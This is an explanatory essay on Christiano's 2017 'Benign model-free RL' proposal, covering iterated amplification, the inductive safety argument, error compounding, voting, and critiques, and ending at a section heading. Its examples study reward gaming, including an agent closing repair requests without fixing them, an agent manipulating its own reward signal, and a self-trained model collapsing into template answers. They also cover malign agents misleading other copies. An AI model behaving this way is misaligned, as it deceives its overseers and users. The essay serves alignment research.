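# Christiano's "Benign model-free RL" (2017): the proposal and its inductive argument

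## What Christiano proposed and what he meant by "benign"

Paul Christiano, an American computer scientist, published "Benign model-free RL" on 19 March 2017. The essay is about AI alignment, the field concerned with building AI systems that work for their users and not against them. He claimed that three ingredients may be enough to train reinforcement learners that perform as well as the best available and never work against their users. The ingredients are reward learning (building the reward from an overseer's judgments), robustness (keeping the agent's aims acceptable on inputs unlike those in its training) and amplification (combining many runs of a fast, weak agent into a slower, stronger system). A slow overseer trains a fast agent, copies of that agent help to form a stronger overseer, and the cycle repeats. His argument for safety is an informal induction. If every step preserves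 the property he called "benign", every agent in the sequence has it.

### The trouble with written rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for turning observations into actions, so that actions that brought high reward become more likely. RL is model-free when the agent does not plan through an explicit model of the world. A model-based chess program looks several moves ahead and compares the positions it would reach, whereas a model-free one has a policy that outputs a move, and no programmer can identify a line of code that makes the move good. The designers have to convey what they want to such an agent through the reward.

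Suppose a landlord trains a model-free agent to handle tenants' repair requests and gives it one point for each request it closes. An agent that has learned little will close requests by sending a plumber, the only way it has found. A better learner discovers that it can mark a request as closed while the tap still drips. An even better one may split a single complaint into ten and close them all. The reward function hasn't changed, but it was a tolerable stand-in for good repairs only while the agent was too weak to find other ways to earn points. Christiano expected that, in general, a reward that only approximates what people want will probably fail once the agent becomes sophisticated enough, unless the reward becomes more sophisticated in parallel.

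Replacing the written rule with human ratings helps up to a point. In Christiano's example, people can train a system to produce city plans that sound good to them. To train one that plans better than people do, they would need to know which plans actually work, and building the cities to find out would cost billions of dollars. Christiano was therefore interested in an overseer whose judgment improves along with the agent's.

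In slides from January of that year, Christiano (2017) had already presented "bootstrapping reward functions" as the aligned analog of model-free RL, with producing the reward function as the key challenge. Code on the slides imports the RL algorithm from a module named "capabilities" and passes a human expert to a function named "hopefully_aligned_agent". The code reflects his plan, in which other researchers supply the learning algorithm, whatever it turns out to be, and alignment researchers supply what it learns from. Christiano wanted aligned versions of whatever AI systems work, because without them developers would have a reason to skimp on alignment and unaligned AI would gain influence. Society would then face a legal and political problem, and its difficulty would depend on how close the technical work had come to producing them.

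### Benign, competent and aligned

Christiano defined "benign" as the opposite of "malign", which he told a critic "just means 'actively optimizing for something bad'". A benign agent does not optimise for anything against its users' interests. He added that such an agent could still cause other kinds of trouble, and could even blow up the world through incompetence.

This is a low bar in one respect, since a program that never outputs anything meets it. Christiano also considered the objection that an AI cannot be benign if it lets manipulative messages from other AIs through to its user. He replied that it can, and compared it to a window, which is benign although it will not protect the person behind it from sights that drive them mad. He treated how well the user fares in such a conflict as a separate matter.

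Suppose the landlord's agent has only ever read requests in English, and when it receives one in Hungarian, it sends an electrician to a blocked drain. On that input the agent is incompetent but still benign. Christiano's scheme allows this, because training has to keep the agent benign on unfamiliar inputs but doesn't have to keep it competent on them. If the Hungarian message instead led the agent to forge tenants' signatures on completion forms, the agent would be both competent and malign, because forgery takes skill and serves an end that the landlord and tenants would both reject. An agent can be malign in this sense without bearing anyone ill will, for example if it closes requests without making repairs in order to raise its count of closed requests.

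Christiano gave a milder case in an April 2018 post, which defined an AI as aligned with an operator H when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". In his example, an assistant goes to the shop for apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano read his definition de dicto, meaning that an aligned assistant aims to do "what H wants" but can be mistaken about what that is. This assistant is therefore aligned. On the de re reading, it would have to aim at the particular things H in fact wants, so it would not be aligned. The assistant is also benign, because its mistake serves no separate goal.

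The 2018 definition is still more demanding than the 2017 word, because the silent program is benign but is not trying to do anything for anybody. Christiano also admitted that "trying" is hard to define for a machine. He thought it would be a mistake to infer a system's aims from the objective its designers optimised it for. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but people do not generally aim at it. The same caution applies to "benign", and it matters for the induction because a good reward does not by itself determine what the trained agent aims at.

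In ALBA, his 2016 scheme, Christiano described an agent as aligned at some capacity *c*. *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* is a critique of that idea, sympathetic to the proposal in practice but sceptical of it in principle. It argues that "aligned" has no meaning separate from capacity, so one cannot speak of raising an agent's capacity while it stays aligned. Its example is a reward function that agrees perfectly with human happiness in ordinary circumstances and in a few odd ones that people can think up. An agent confined to those circumstances will look aligned, but an agent with greater capacity can bring about circumstances nobody thought of, where the reward function may not match human happiness.

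Moving from "aligned at capacity *c*" to "benign" weakens this objection but does not remove it. The newer term concerns what the agent is optimising for, not how well a reward matches human happiness. However, an agent whose aims match its users' interests in every familiar situation but diverge from them in an unfamiliar one will pass every test until it encounters that situation. Christiano conceded in 2018 that the concept becomes unclear for the least capable agents, because if an assistant cannot recognise or communicate with H, it may be meaningless to ask whether it is aligned with H.

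Other critics thought the narrow definitions left out too much. Wei Dai, a regular commentator on Christiano's work, objected that the 2018 version classifies urgent problems as matters of "competence" and implies that they matter less. His examples were helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended the split because an AI that tries to help might make mistakes but seems much less likely to cause human extinction. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to covertly rank research problems, and withdrew a remark of his own that had done so. He was more tentative about "benign" than the induction might suggest. He told the critic who had raised manipulative messages that the dispute could wait until, among other things, he knew whether the word "makes sense as an abstraction".

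### The posts behind the essay and the standards they set

The essay combines about a year of work. Christiano published ALBA on 23 February 2016 and "Capability amplification", on turning a weak policy into a stronger one by spending more computation, on 2 October 2016. "Directions and desiderata", published on 6 February 2017, named the research areas that the March essay then combined into one scheme. He regarded ALBA as one implementation of the general strategy, and thought the strategy was much more important. The Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, republished the essay in late 2018. The text uses "AI control", the older name for alignment, which Christiano had taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He switched to "alignment" during 2017, after an email discussion with staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley.

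The February post also set out what Christiano wanted from any solution: it should be secure, competitive and scalable.

Christiano used "secure" to mean that a method should hold up in the least convenient world, as if nature were an adversary, and that researchers should have arguments for trusting it as well as test results. The system could perform poorly in the worst case, but it must never respond to a bad input by actively trying to hurt people, at least while they keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. This amounts to requiring benign behaviour on every input.

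A competitive method produces a system about as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build. Christiano made this more precise by asking that the resources devoted to alignment grow sublinearly, so that their share of the total shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful. His main reason for wanting competitive methods was strategic. If caution makes systems less efficient, whoever accepts the most risk will build the most efficient ones, and a country that restricts its own industry has to persuade its rivals to do the same. He also distrusted his own optimism, because researchers can tell fairly easily whether a method is plausibly competitive but have great trouble predicting how far short an uncompetitive one will fall.

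A method is scalable if it keeps working just as well when the underlying learning becomes much more powerful. Christiano thought this requirement probably rules out every approach built on a hand-engineered reward, including the landlord's.

Christiano told critics that he was aiming for a recipe that takes the intermediate products of a line of AI research (the hardware, the class of models, the optimisation algorithms) and turns them into a benign AI that can compete with whatever that research would otherwise have produced. He first wanted the extra work to stay constant regardless of the project's size, but decided this was too strong and asked only that it grow sublinearly. He expected such recipes to exist for some lines of research but not others. If a recipe demonstrably could not exist for a line of research, he believed he could persuade people to treat that line with care.

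Dai doubted that the competitive standard was attainable, because an AI that answers to complex human values, or keeps a human controller at its core, is more complicated than one with a simple goal and so harder to design, maintain and secure. He also thought that proving one technique impossible to align would cover only a tiny part of the space of possible designs. A reader of the republished February post raised a more practical worry, that researchers might spend years without finding a provably robust method or showing that none exists, while the systems people actually trained turned out robust enough never to fail catastrophically. Christiano accepted that his standards might prove infeasible. If so, he wanted a clear account of the obstacle, to help researchers choose a less ambitious target. This answers the reader's worry only if research can identify whatever obstacle exists.

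### How much the essay claims

Christiano gave the basic strategy "a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually training benign, state-of-the-art, model-free RL agents. This was not a forecast that AI as a whole will turn out safe. He called the scheme extremely incomplete. Nobody had formalised its two central claims, that all the agents are benign and that the last of them matches the state of the art, and he was unsure whether anyone could do so completely. He thought the largest technical uncertainty was whether training could make the agents robust enough to avoid malign behaviour in general.

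The scheme also covers only the parts of a system that learn end to end, i.e. parts trained as a whole, from input to output. This includes evolution-like search, which Christiano pointed out because alignment researchers had long regarded evolution as very bad news for control. It doesn't include hand-built planning. If a chess program combines a trained position evaluator with a hand-coded search through future moves, the scheme could apply only to the evaluator. Christiano wanted other researchers to develop aligned variants of every such technique in parallel, and named model-based RL with extensive planning as a likely sticking point. The critic who had asked about manipulative messages suggested that two techniques might each have a benign version while their combination had none that could compete. Christiano planned to get each technique working, then the combinations that people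 seemed likeliest to deploy. He expected that handling the parts would often, but not always, be enough to handle the whole.

Jessica Taylor (2017), who had earlier worked at MIRI, based an objection on this restriction in *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*. As she described it, Christiano takes a system that would do something bad and designs an equally powerful one that would do something good. She argued that ALBA can do this only where the bad system gets its power from learning. It can match object recognition, because the world supplies feedback on whether the object was a cat, but not philosophy, because human philosophy does not consist of responses to feedback. Taylor listed other systems that people might have reason to think are powerful without being able to explain that power as learning: one organised very like a human brain, one that natural selection produces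 in a single large world, and one that reasons according to an improved human theory of reasoning. ALBA could not provide an equivalent if a rival built any of these.

In a comment on her post, Christiano agreed that AI has many drivers other than learning, but gave reasons for starting with learning. It was the dominant component of powerful AI at the time, which made it both more urgent and easier to study, and it posed a much harder safety problem than the other techniques under discussion. It also seemed to him to be the hard part of analysing the alternatives, and he got stuck on it whenever he tried to think through evolution or brain-inspired designs.

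Most of this reply is about what to work on first, and on that it is persuasive. Only the last point is about which systems the method covers, and there Christiano only describes where his own attempts had stalled. If a hybrid of learning and planning outperforms every pure learner, the essay's method would not produce a competitive system, even if its claim about model-free RL were entirely correct. Christiano thought an AI made of learning alone was the single most likely route to powerful systems, but still not particularly likely. He thought the learned components have to be benign whether they make up the whole system or part of it.

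## The training loop, how capable its agents should become, and what it costs

### One round of the loop

Christiano's loop starts with a human expert, H, whom he assumes to be benign. H's judgments provide the reward for training an agent, A, which is less capable than H but runs far faster. Roughly, A can do a task if H can do it and the learning algorithm can learn it. Training alone therefore reduces capability, so if A trained a successor in the same way, and that successor trained another, each would be weaker than the last.

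Amplification has to make up the loss. In the essay's example, H has an hour to reach a decision and can consult A thousands of times. Christiano writes this combination as Hᴬ. It is thousands of times more expensive to run than A, but it only has to supervise training, so it can be slow. Hᴬ trains a new agent, A⁺, which runs as fast as A and should be more capable. H with A⁺'s help is then a stronger overseer than Hᴬ, and it trains the next agent.

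The January 2017 slides outline the same cycle. Christiano lists many problems still to solve in them, including that "Human+agent+time must outperform the agent, while remaining aligned".

Christiano's 2016 post on capability amplification works through a small example with a limit of twenty seconds. H has to find out whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. H asks A directly, but A doesn't know. H then asks how people quantify solubility, and A answers that they measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. With two more questions, H learns that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar, and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. H worked out how to combine the facts that A supplied. If Hᴬ then judges a new agent's answers to questions of this kind, that agent, A⁺, can learn to make the comparison in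 one step. H can then spend the next round on something harder, such as how to separate salt from sugar once they are mixed.

### Training one agent in place of many

A sequence of separate agents is convenient to analyse, but Christiano would have been surprised to see it work in practice, because it might add a lot of overhead and nobody trained systems that way. He therefore sketched a version with a single agent, which trains continuously while H consults it to produce the rewards. One can still think of this as a sequence in which the agent at time *t* oversees the agent at time *t* + 1, and each agent starts from its predecessor's state.

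Using the same agent to do the work and to help H evaluate it creates a new risk. Suppose the landlord's agent closes repair requests, and H checks each repair by asking the same agent whether the tap still drips. If the agent has drifted into always answering "no", it earns full reward for closing a request while the tap still drips. If H also relies on the agent to judge its answers, the false "no" earns full reward too, so training reinforces both habits. Christiano called such states "unattractive equilibria", in which the agent manipulates the reward function and the manipulated function rewards it for doing so.

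He suggested two remedies. H can sometimes judge without the agent's help, in this case by going to look at the tap, or H can consult an old version of the agent, whose answers current training cannot change. Researchers sometimes use old versions this way to stabilise self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against copies of itself. Both remedies bring back part of the original sequence, though perhaps with less computation. Neither helps with another difficulty Christiano raised. Designers can hold back each of several separate agents so that capability rises gradually, but he saw no straightforward way to do that with a single agent.

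Later experiments on language models have produced a simple analogue of the bad equilibrium. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a mathematics model write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded every solution whose answer agreed with the most common one. With two sets of training problems, the model matched the peak performance of training on correct answers, although it was never given any. With a third set, of 17,398 problems, its accuracy on separate test problems rose for about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By the end the model was producing nearly random text followed by a template answer that hardly depended on the problem, and every solution earned the reward because they all agreed.

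That experiment had no H, and the model had no overseer to deceive. But one model produced both the behaviour and the standard for judging it, which is the feature that worried Christiano. Shafayat and colleagues proposed stopping training early, at a point chosen using a few problems with known answers. This resembles Christiano's first remedy because the check doesn't depend on the model.

Such a collapse isn't inevitable. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models with strong earlier training in a subject could keep improving when trained on rewards derived from their own outputs. Models without it soon reached the maximum reward and learned little that transferred to new problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still calls the question of when training without labels works "unsettled".

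### How ALBA fills in the steps

The 2017 essay leaves open which learning algorithm to use, how the overseer delivers rewards, and exactly how H and A work together. For the last, it only names a preferred method, meta-execution, which was developed from the method in ALBA. ALBA had specified all three a year earlier.

ALBA keeps the agents separate, in two interleaved sequences of fast learned agents (Aⁿ) and slow overseers (Bⁿ). The first overseer is the human. Each overseer trains the next fast agent, and amplification turns that agent into the next overseer. Designers deliberately limit ("throttle") each learner's capability so that it stays weaker than the overseer judging it. The safety argument then needs one lemma about amplification and one about oversight.

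The overseer is slow, so ALBA uses semi-supervised reinforcement learning to reduce how often it must score the learner. The learner acts many times without a score, and the overseer computes a reward only when the learning algorithm requests one. The learner still has to perform well when it isn't scored.

For amplification, ALBA uses what Christiano called annotated functional programming. In the code he wrote for *ALBA*, an agent receives a message and can do only a few things with it, chiefly view part of it, ask a fresh agent a question, or reply. A message can contain numbered pointers to other messages, so an agent can ask for the sum of two numbers by passing on the pointers, without opening either number. In the case of salt and sugar, H could ask two fresh agents for one quantity each, then give a third agent pointers to both replies and ask it to compare them. Nothing in the system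 changes once it exists, so any follow-up to an agent's reply goes to a new agent that remembers the exchange. The original agent remains available, with no memory of the exchange.

The code made the proposal precise but didn't test it on real learners, because it uses stand-ins for the AI capabilities it would need. According to the documentation, it also has "deal-breaking problems" that would leave a powerful system unaligned. One variant does work, and it replaces the learning algorithm with a program that memorises what the overseer did in each situation and asks the overseer again in any new one. But according to the documentation, getting this variant to do anything would probably be hard.

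### Whether the agents reach the state of the art

Christiano's argument that the final agent matches the state of the art depends on three conditions. First, for every level of capability below the maximum, some agent below that level must rise above it when amplified. Second, amplification must be monotonic: if agent A is at least as capable as agent B, amplified A must be at least as capable as amplified B. Third, training must yield an agent at least as capable as the infimum of the overseer and the learning algorithm, which on a single scale is the lower of the two.

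Let capability run from 0 to 100, and let the learning algorithm's limit be 80. Suppose the agents in the sequence climb towards 60 but never pass it. By the first condition, some agent below 60 has an amplified version above 60. The sequence eventually reaches an agent at least as capable as that one, and by monotonicity its amplified version is also above 60. Training with this amplified version as overseer returns an agent whose level is at least the lower of the overseer's level and 80. Both are above 60, so the next agent passes 60, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning applied at 80 shows that the sequence reaches 80 after a finite number of rounds.

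Steady improvement would not be enough. If each round of amplification only halves an agent's distance from a capability level of 60, an agent at 40 leads to successors at 50, 55, 57.5 and so on, none of which reaches 60.

Christiano had already looked for barriers of this kind, which he called obstructions, in 2016. He defined an obstruction as a division of policies into a lower and an upper group such that amplifying a policy from the lower group never produces one as good as any in the upper group. His informal example was writing a textbook on general relativity. H works for one day at a time and has never encountered calculus, so perhaps no single copy of H can understand the theory in that time. The understanding would have to be spread across many copies that together write correct sentences, which he thought sounded hard.

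He also gave an exact example in which H's brain encodes a random yes-or-no function of strings of bits, H can take in one bit per second, and asking H is the only way to learn the function's values. If each amplification lasts *N* seconds, no number of rounds will yield the value for a string of *N* + 1 bits. Christiano didn't mind this if the function's values were just noise, but if they held information about how to make accurate predictions, an agent without them could lose to a competitor that had them.

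Another difficulty for the argument arises when agents have more than one skill. Christiano pictured capability as a lattice rather than a single scale, an ordering in which two agents may be incomparable because each is better than the other at something. A case with two skills is enough to check his conditions.

Suppose the current agent's levels in two skills are (1,1). Amplification produces an overseer at (1,2), which is better at the second skill and no worse at the first. The learning algorithm's limit is (2,1), so it can learn more of the first skill but no more of the second. The infimum of (1,2) and (2,1) takes the lower number in each position, which gives (1,1) again. Training therefore guarantees nothing better than the agent it started from, so the loop can stall even though the algorithm could support an agent at (2,1).

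This happens if "above" means better in at least one skill and worse in none. All three conditions can still hold under that definition. Suppose each skill can be any number from zero up, and amplification takes every agent with both skills at 1 or less to (1,2) and adds 2 to both skills of every other agent. This rule is monotonic and crosses every level except the lowest, which has nothing below it, but an agent at (1,1) can stay there forever.

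The example tests the argument as Christiano sketched it and doesn't estimate how often real systems would stall. The problem goes away here if "above" means better in every skill, because the overseer would then also be ahead in the first skill and training could keep that gain. But amplification would have to do much more to meet that condition. Christiano had warned that the whole argument rests on "a leaky abstraction of 'capabilities'".

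A critic later raised a similar practical case. Christiano had suggested that an amplified system could translate a sentence by listing the possible meanings of its phrases, checking for idioms and weighing how plausible each combination was. The critic replied that machine learning could already learn to translate but, as far as he knew, could not learn to apply linguistics in this way. The method would then require the learner to acquire a skill it could not learn in order to acquire one it could. Christiano accepted this as a general restriction on the method. He thought the problem would be mostly trivial without this restriction, because people could do all the work of designing an aligned AI inside the amplified system and then delegate to the result.

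### What oversight adds to the cost

Christiano's competitive standard limits cost as well as performance, and he estimated the overhead with a formula:

total overhead = (extra training) + (share of calls that go to the overseer) × (cost of an overseer call relative to an agent call)

The first term covers the extra agent runs that reward learning and robustness require. Christiano said he would be happy with values like 10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%. In this example, the algorithm calls the overseer once per 10,000 agent calls, and each overseer call takes as much compute as 1,000 agent calls, so the overseer adds the other 10%.

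The result depends heavily on how often training calls the overseer. Elsewhere in the essay Christiano mentioned one overseer call per hundred agent calls as a possible figure. With the other values unchanged, the overhead becomes 10% + 1% × 1000 = 1010%, so the scheme needs about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Whether it can compete at all therefore depends partly on ALBA's practice of computing rewards only on request. Training also takes up the human's time. At one overseer call in 10,000, a training run with ten million agent calls needs 1,000 judgments, which is about half a working year if each takes H an hour.

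Training *N* separate agents could also multiply the compute required by *N*, which Christiano thought would make the scheme unworkable. The single-agent version avoids this increase, and reusing one agent's learned parameters in the next might too. Earlier agents may also need less compute because they are less capable. If each takes a fifth as long to train as its successor, the earlier agents together add 20% + 4% + 0.8% and so on, or 25% in total. Combined with the 20% overhead on every agent, this brings the total to 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5 times the compute of ordinary training.

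A constant 50% overhead would still miss Christiano's main goal, sublinear overhead. He thought it plausible but far from certain that the share taken by extra training would shrink as algorithms improve. Time spent on reward learning might improve the agent's performance anyway, and concepts such as deferring to human control might not become much harder to learn as tasks grow more complex.

### From the 2018 experiment to present-day training

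Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei published the first substantial test of the loop the following year. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), they trained a neural network, X, on five toy problems in which an expert can break a question into easier ones. In one, the task was to find where an element ends up after many applications of a permutation, a rule for rearranging a set of up to 64 elements. To find its position after 20 applications, the expert asks X where the element is after 10, then where an element starting from there would be after another 10. The expert can look up the effect of a single application directly. The other problems were finding distances in a graph, finding the root of a tree, following a chain of variable assignments and adding up a function's values over a pattern.

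X began by answering at random. The expert could handle the simplest questions without X, and X learned to copy those answers. The expert could then use X to answer slightly harder questions. A second network learned to imitate how the expert split questions and combined answers, so the expert didn't have to take part every time. Christiano and colleagues generated the training answers with an average of X over about the last 1,000 batches instead of its latest state. Early trials suggested that this made training more stable. The method resembles the remedy of consulting an old version of the agent.

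X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a network trained on correct answers. The expert answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per task, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Computation per question roughly doubled. Christiano had hoped for an overhead of only 20%, though the experiment was not a serious attempt to minimise it.

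The result supports the claim that a learner can keep up with an overseer built partly from itself, but it has little bearing on the rest of the essay. The "expert" was a hand-written algorithm, so the result doesn't show whether people can break up messy real tasks. X also learned by imitating answers instead of maximising a reward, and these puzzles gave it little opportunity to be malign.

*Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning on language models. For each prompt, the current model writes eight responses. A frozen copy of the model from before training merges them into one reference answer, then turns that answer into at least five yes-or-no criteria. For a question about mild hypertension, these might include recommending a doctor and avoiding a definitive diagnosis. GPT-4o checks each response against the criteria, and the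 fraction it satisfies becomes its reward.

The method improved three small models by up to 30% over their starting scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded with criteria written by physicians. On mathematics problems, with one of the models, merging eight responses gave 85% accuracy, compared with 81% for a majority vote. The merging step did more than give the model another attempt, since merging a single response raised accuracy only from 79% to 80%. On about 1% of questions, the merged answer was right even though all eight responses were wrong.

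*Compute as Teacher* thus has a form of amplification and a reward built from the amplified system's output. Using a frozen copy is also consistent with Christiano's advice to rely on an old version of the agent. But no human takes part in the loop, and the method lacks both adversarial training to keep the model benign on unfamiliar inputs and any way to inspect how the model arrived at a response. Because the method never replaces the frozen copy with a better one, the overseer improves only through the responses it receives.

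Jayalath and colleagues also found that this improvement levels off. As training proceeds, the eight responses become more alike, so the merging step has fewer disagreements to resolve. Christiano's first condition has to rule out amplification that helps less each time it succeeds, because ever smaller gains can level off below the capability that the learning algorithm could support.

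## The induction, and whether amplification keeps a system benign

Agents that reach the state of the art could still work against their users. Christiano's argument that they won't is an induction, which starts from a property of the first member of a sequence and shows that each member passes it to the next:

1. The first overseer, the human H, is benign.
2. Training under a benign overseer produces a benign agent.
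3. Amplifying a benign agent produces a benign system, which becomes the next overseer.
4. Therefore every agent in the sequence is benign.

Christiano called the conclusion plausible but did not formalise the argument. The premises about training and amplification assume working solutions to both problems. An amplification method that gave the system new preferences would not count as working, so the premise about amplification is close to true by definition. The open question is whether any method can satisfy that premise while also making the system more capable.

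ALBA's counterpart to that premise is its bootstrapping lemma, which is a stronger claim because it requires amplification to turn an agent that is aligned at one capacity into an overseer that is aligned at a greater one, whereas the 2017 essay treats capability separately. Christiano supported the lemma by arguing that the amplified system can always defer to A. If H sees no way to improve on A's answer, H can pass it on unchanged and do no worse than A. But H has to recognise when to do this, and a system that always deferred would never become more capable. The danger arises when H departs from A's answer or combines many answers, which H must do for amplification to be useful.

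### How errors compound

Suppose an agent is malign on one input in 10⁹, H calls it 1,000 times for each decision, and a single malign answer can spoil the decision. The chance of a spoiled decision is at most 1,000 × 10⁻⁹, or 10⁻⁶. If the next agent learns to fail as often as the overseer that trained it, this bound rises to 10⁻³ after the second round and to 1 after the third. If the failures are independent, the actual chance is about 63% after the third round and practically 100% after the fourth.

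Christiano acknowledges that the probability of error may grow exponentially through the induction, in which case the premise about amplification would need strengthening. In October 2016 he had described what was missing, which he called "reliability amplification", as using a policy that usually works to build one that works significantly more often.

The type of training determines how much of the overseer's error reaches the next agent. An agent that imitates its overseer also copies the failures. With reinforcement learning, Christiano argued, an overseer that fails 1% of the time changes the reward by only 0.01, so the agent should still avoid highly undesirable actions. This helps if the failures are scattered, but if the overseer always fails on the same kind of action, the reward for that action is wrong. Christiano added that if training can't optimise the reward to arbitrary precision,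 the agent may always have some chance of making a bad decision, which amplification could multiply.

### Correcting errors by voting

Engineers make unreliable computers more reliable by running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. Majority voting can also reverse the growth of error in Christiano's loop. If an agent fails with probability 10⁻⁷, a thousand calls raise the bound on the amplified system's failure probability to 10⁻⁴. If three such systems vote, the majority is wrong only when at least two fail, which has a probability of about 3 × (10⁻⁴)², or 3 × 10⁻⁸. This is lower than the original agent's failure probability, and another round of amplification and voting reduces it to about 3 × 10⁻⁹.

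This works only if the agent starts with a failure probability below the break-even point, which is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ in this example. An agent that starts at 10⁻⁶ ends the round at 3 × 10⁻⁶. The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently and that training adds no errors of its own. If each round of training added even 10⁻⁶ to the failure probability, the total would stay above the break-even point and grow.

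Voting on each of the thousand calls is more effective than voting once at the end. Each call then fails with probability 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the whole decision with probability 3 × 10⁻¹¹, using the same 3,000 calls. Voting on each call doesn't correct mistakes that H makes in combining the answers. Christiano's code for ALBA takes the vote on each call. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies the same principle to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. It splits the puzzle into the smallest possible subtasks and has language models vote on each. A system that errs on 1% of steps should fail after about 100 steps, but this method completed more than a million without an error.

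Each step of that puzzle has a definite right answer, so models that work correctly agree, but Christiano's agents may have many acceptable actions. He therefore proposed that three agents talk for a while, each suggest an action, and then vote for every suggestion they approve of, with a random choice among the most approved. But if there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents with good answers can't recognise one another's as good, no vote will bring the error below 1%. Plans that take several steps are harder still, because choosing one agent's first step may commit the group to a plan that only that agent knows how to finish. A malign agent much cleverer than the other two could also mislead them in ways they can't detect.

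Squaring the error is therefore the best case. Suppose one of the three agents is malign, which is about three times as likely as a single agent failing. If the other two cannot recognise a good action, the malign agent's choice wins a third of the time and the vote doesn't reduce the error. If it wins only 1% of the time, the vote cuts the error to 3% of its original level. A vote among three such votes would cut it to 0.09%, barely enough to offset the increase in error from a thousand calls, and would take nine times the computation.

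Voting also takes time that the agents could have used for the task, so it lowers capability. For Christiano's scheme to work, amplification must add more capability for each tenfold loss of reliability than voting removes for each tenfold gain in reliability. He thought this was "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing".

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. ALBA already included a warning about simultaneous failures, and an input that misleads one copy of an agent is likely to mislead the others. Even different language models often fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

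*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured this effect in rough numerical estimates. Errors by different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and by the same formula 30 of those are worth about 1.1. The second figure is closer to Christiano's loop, which uses copies of one agent, though it concerns mistakes rather than malign behaviour. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) recommends choosing the voting threshold based on how errors coincide and how harmful each kind of mistake is. A group could require unanimity before a dangerous action, but no threshold prevents a failure that every member shares.

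Christiano's loop could tolerate very few shared failures. If 1% of an agent's failures affect all the copies at once, voting cannot reduce the failure rate below 1% of its original level. Making a thousand calls then multiplies that rate by 1,000, so the system becomes ten times less reliable with every round. To keep reliability from declining, no more than one failure in a thousand can be common to all the copies.

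### In what sense H is benign

Christiano wanted benign behaviour on every input, and no human meets that standard. He listed trickery, threats and interface bugs as things that could make human judgment go surprisingly wrong. A process that searches hard for H's approval would tend to find inputs that cause these errors, and an agent that learns from H would inherit the same weaknesses.

His remedy was to measure how difficult it is to find an input on which a policy behaves badly. By this measure humans are fairly secure, since other humans can't reliably exploit them, and he thought that was enough to start the process. Each round of amplification would then have to multiply the difficulty of finding a bad input, a requirement he called "security amplification". He hoped to meet it with meta-execution, which shows each copy of the agent only small pieces of a message. For example, if a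 certain phrase makes the agent fail, copies that each handle one word might work out the meaning of a sentence without any of them reading the phrase. He later added a note that meta-execution clearly could not achieve security amplification on its own.

The scheme itself may also put pressure on H. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) imagined an H who trusts their own judgment but not that of the people who will later oversee more powerful agents. This H might use the current agents to work out how to manipulate those overseers, and training would then pass the skill on. H could do this out of conscience, believing the later decisions matter too much to leave to others. The premise that H is benign therefore has to cover how H behaves as one participant in a long process, as well as how H answers ordinary questions.

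### Benign parts and malign wholes

Amplification could fail even if H and every copy of the agent were benign. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned. He adapted the philosopher John Searle's story of a person who knows no Chinese but produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules for manipulating symbols. In Yudkowsky's view, the whole system can understand Chinese although the person does not. Likewise, the person has no way to express their own taste in food when the system orders from a restaurant. If good people carry out the steps of a computer program by hand and none of them understands what it is doing, their goodness doesn't affect the result.

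Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that depends on calculus. Suppose each agent runs for one day, starting with arithmetic and understanding algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky could not see how any number of these agents would invent the technique unless they were blindly running a larger AI program. He argued that they also could not tell whether the technique was being used for good or evil, because they would not understand it or the thoughts that used it.

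Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, but said he had never argued that a system of aligned parts is automatically aligned. He attributed misalignment to "specific optimization pressures in the system that create trouble". He planned to start with weak agents without such optimisation, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing it, and repeat.

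The landlord's agents illustrate what Christiano has to exclude. Suppose one copy drafts a thousand replies to a tenant with a dripping tap, other copies estimate how likely each reply is to end the complaint, and another sends the highest-scoring one. Each copy does a harmless job honestly, but the reply sent may frighten the tenant into withdrawing the complaint, because it was selected for ending complaints. Christiano's narrower premise rules out that kind of selection. It also rules out blindly running an unknown AI program, so Yudkowsky's example does not refute it.

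Whether a system can become powerful without such optimisation remains in dispute. Christiano described this as a disagreement about how far people can break cognitive work into parts, and proposed settling it by experiment on simple tasks where their intuitions differed. Yudkowsky also questioned a comparison with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which trains a network to approximate the results of a search and then uses the network to search better. AlphaGo has an outside check on whether it is still pursuing the right goal, because the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas Christiano's loop has only its participants' judgments. Christiano answered that humans, even with little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

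### Which property the agents pass on

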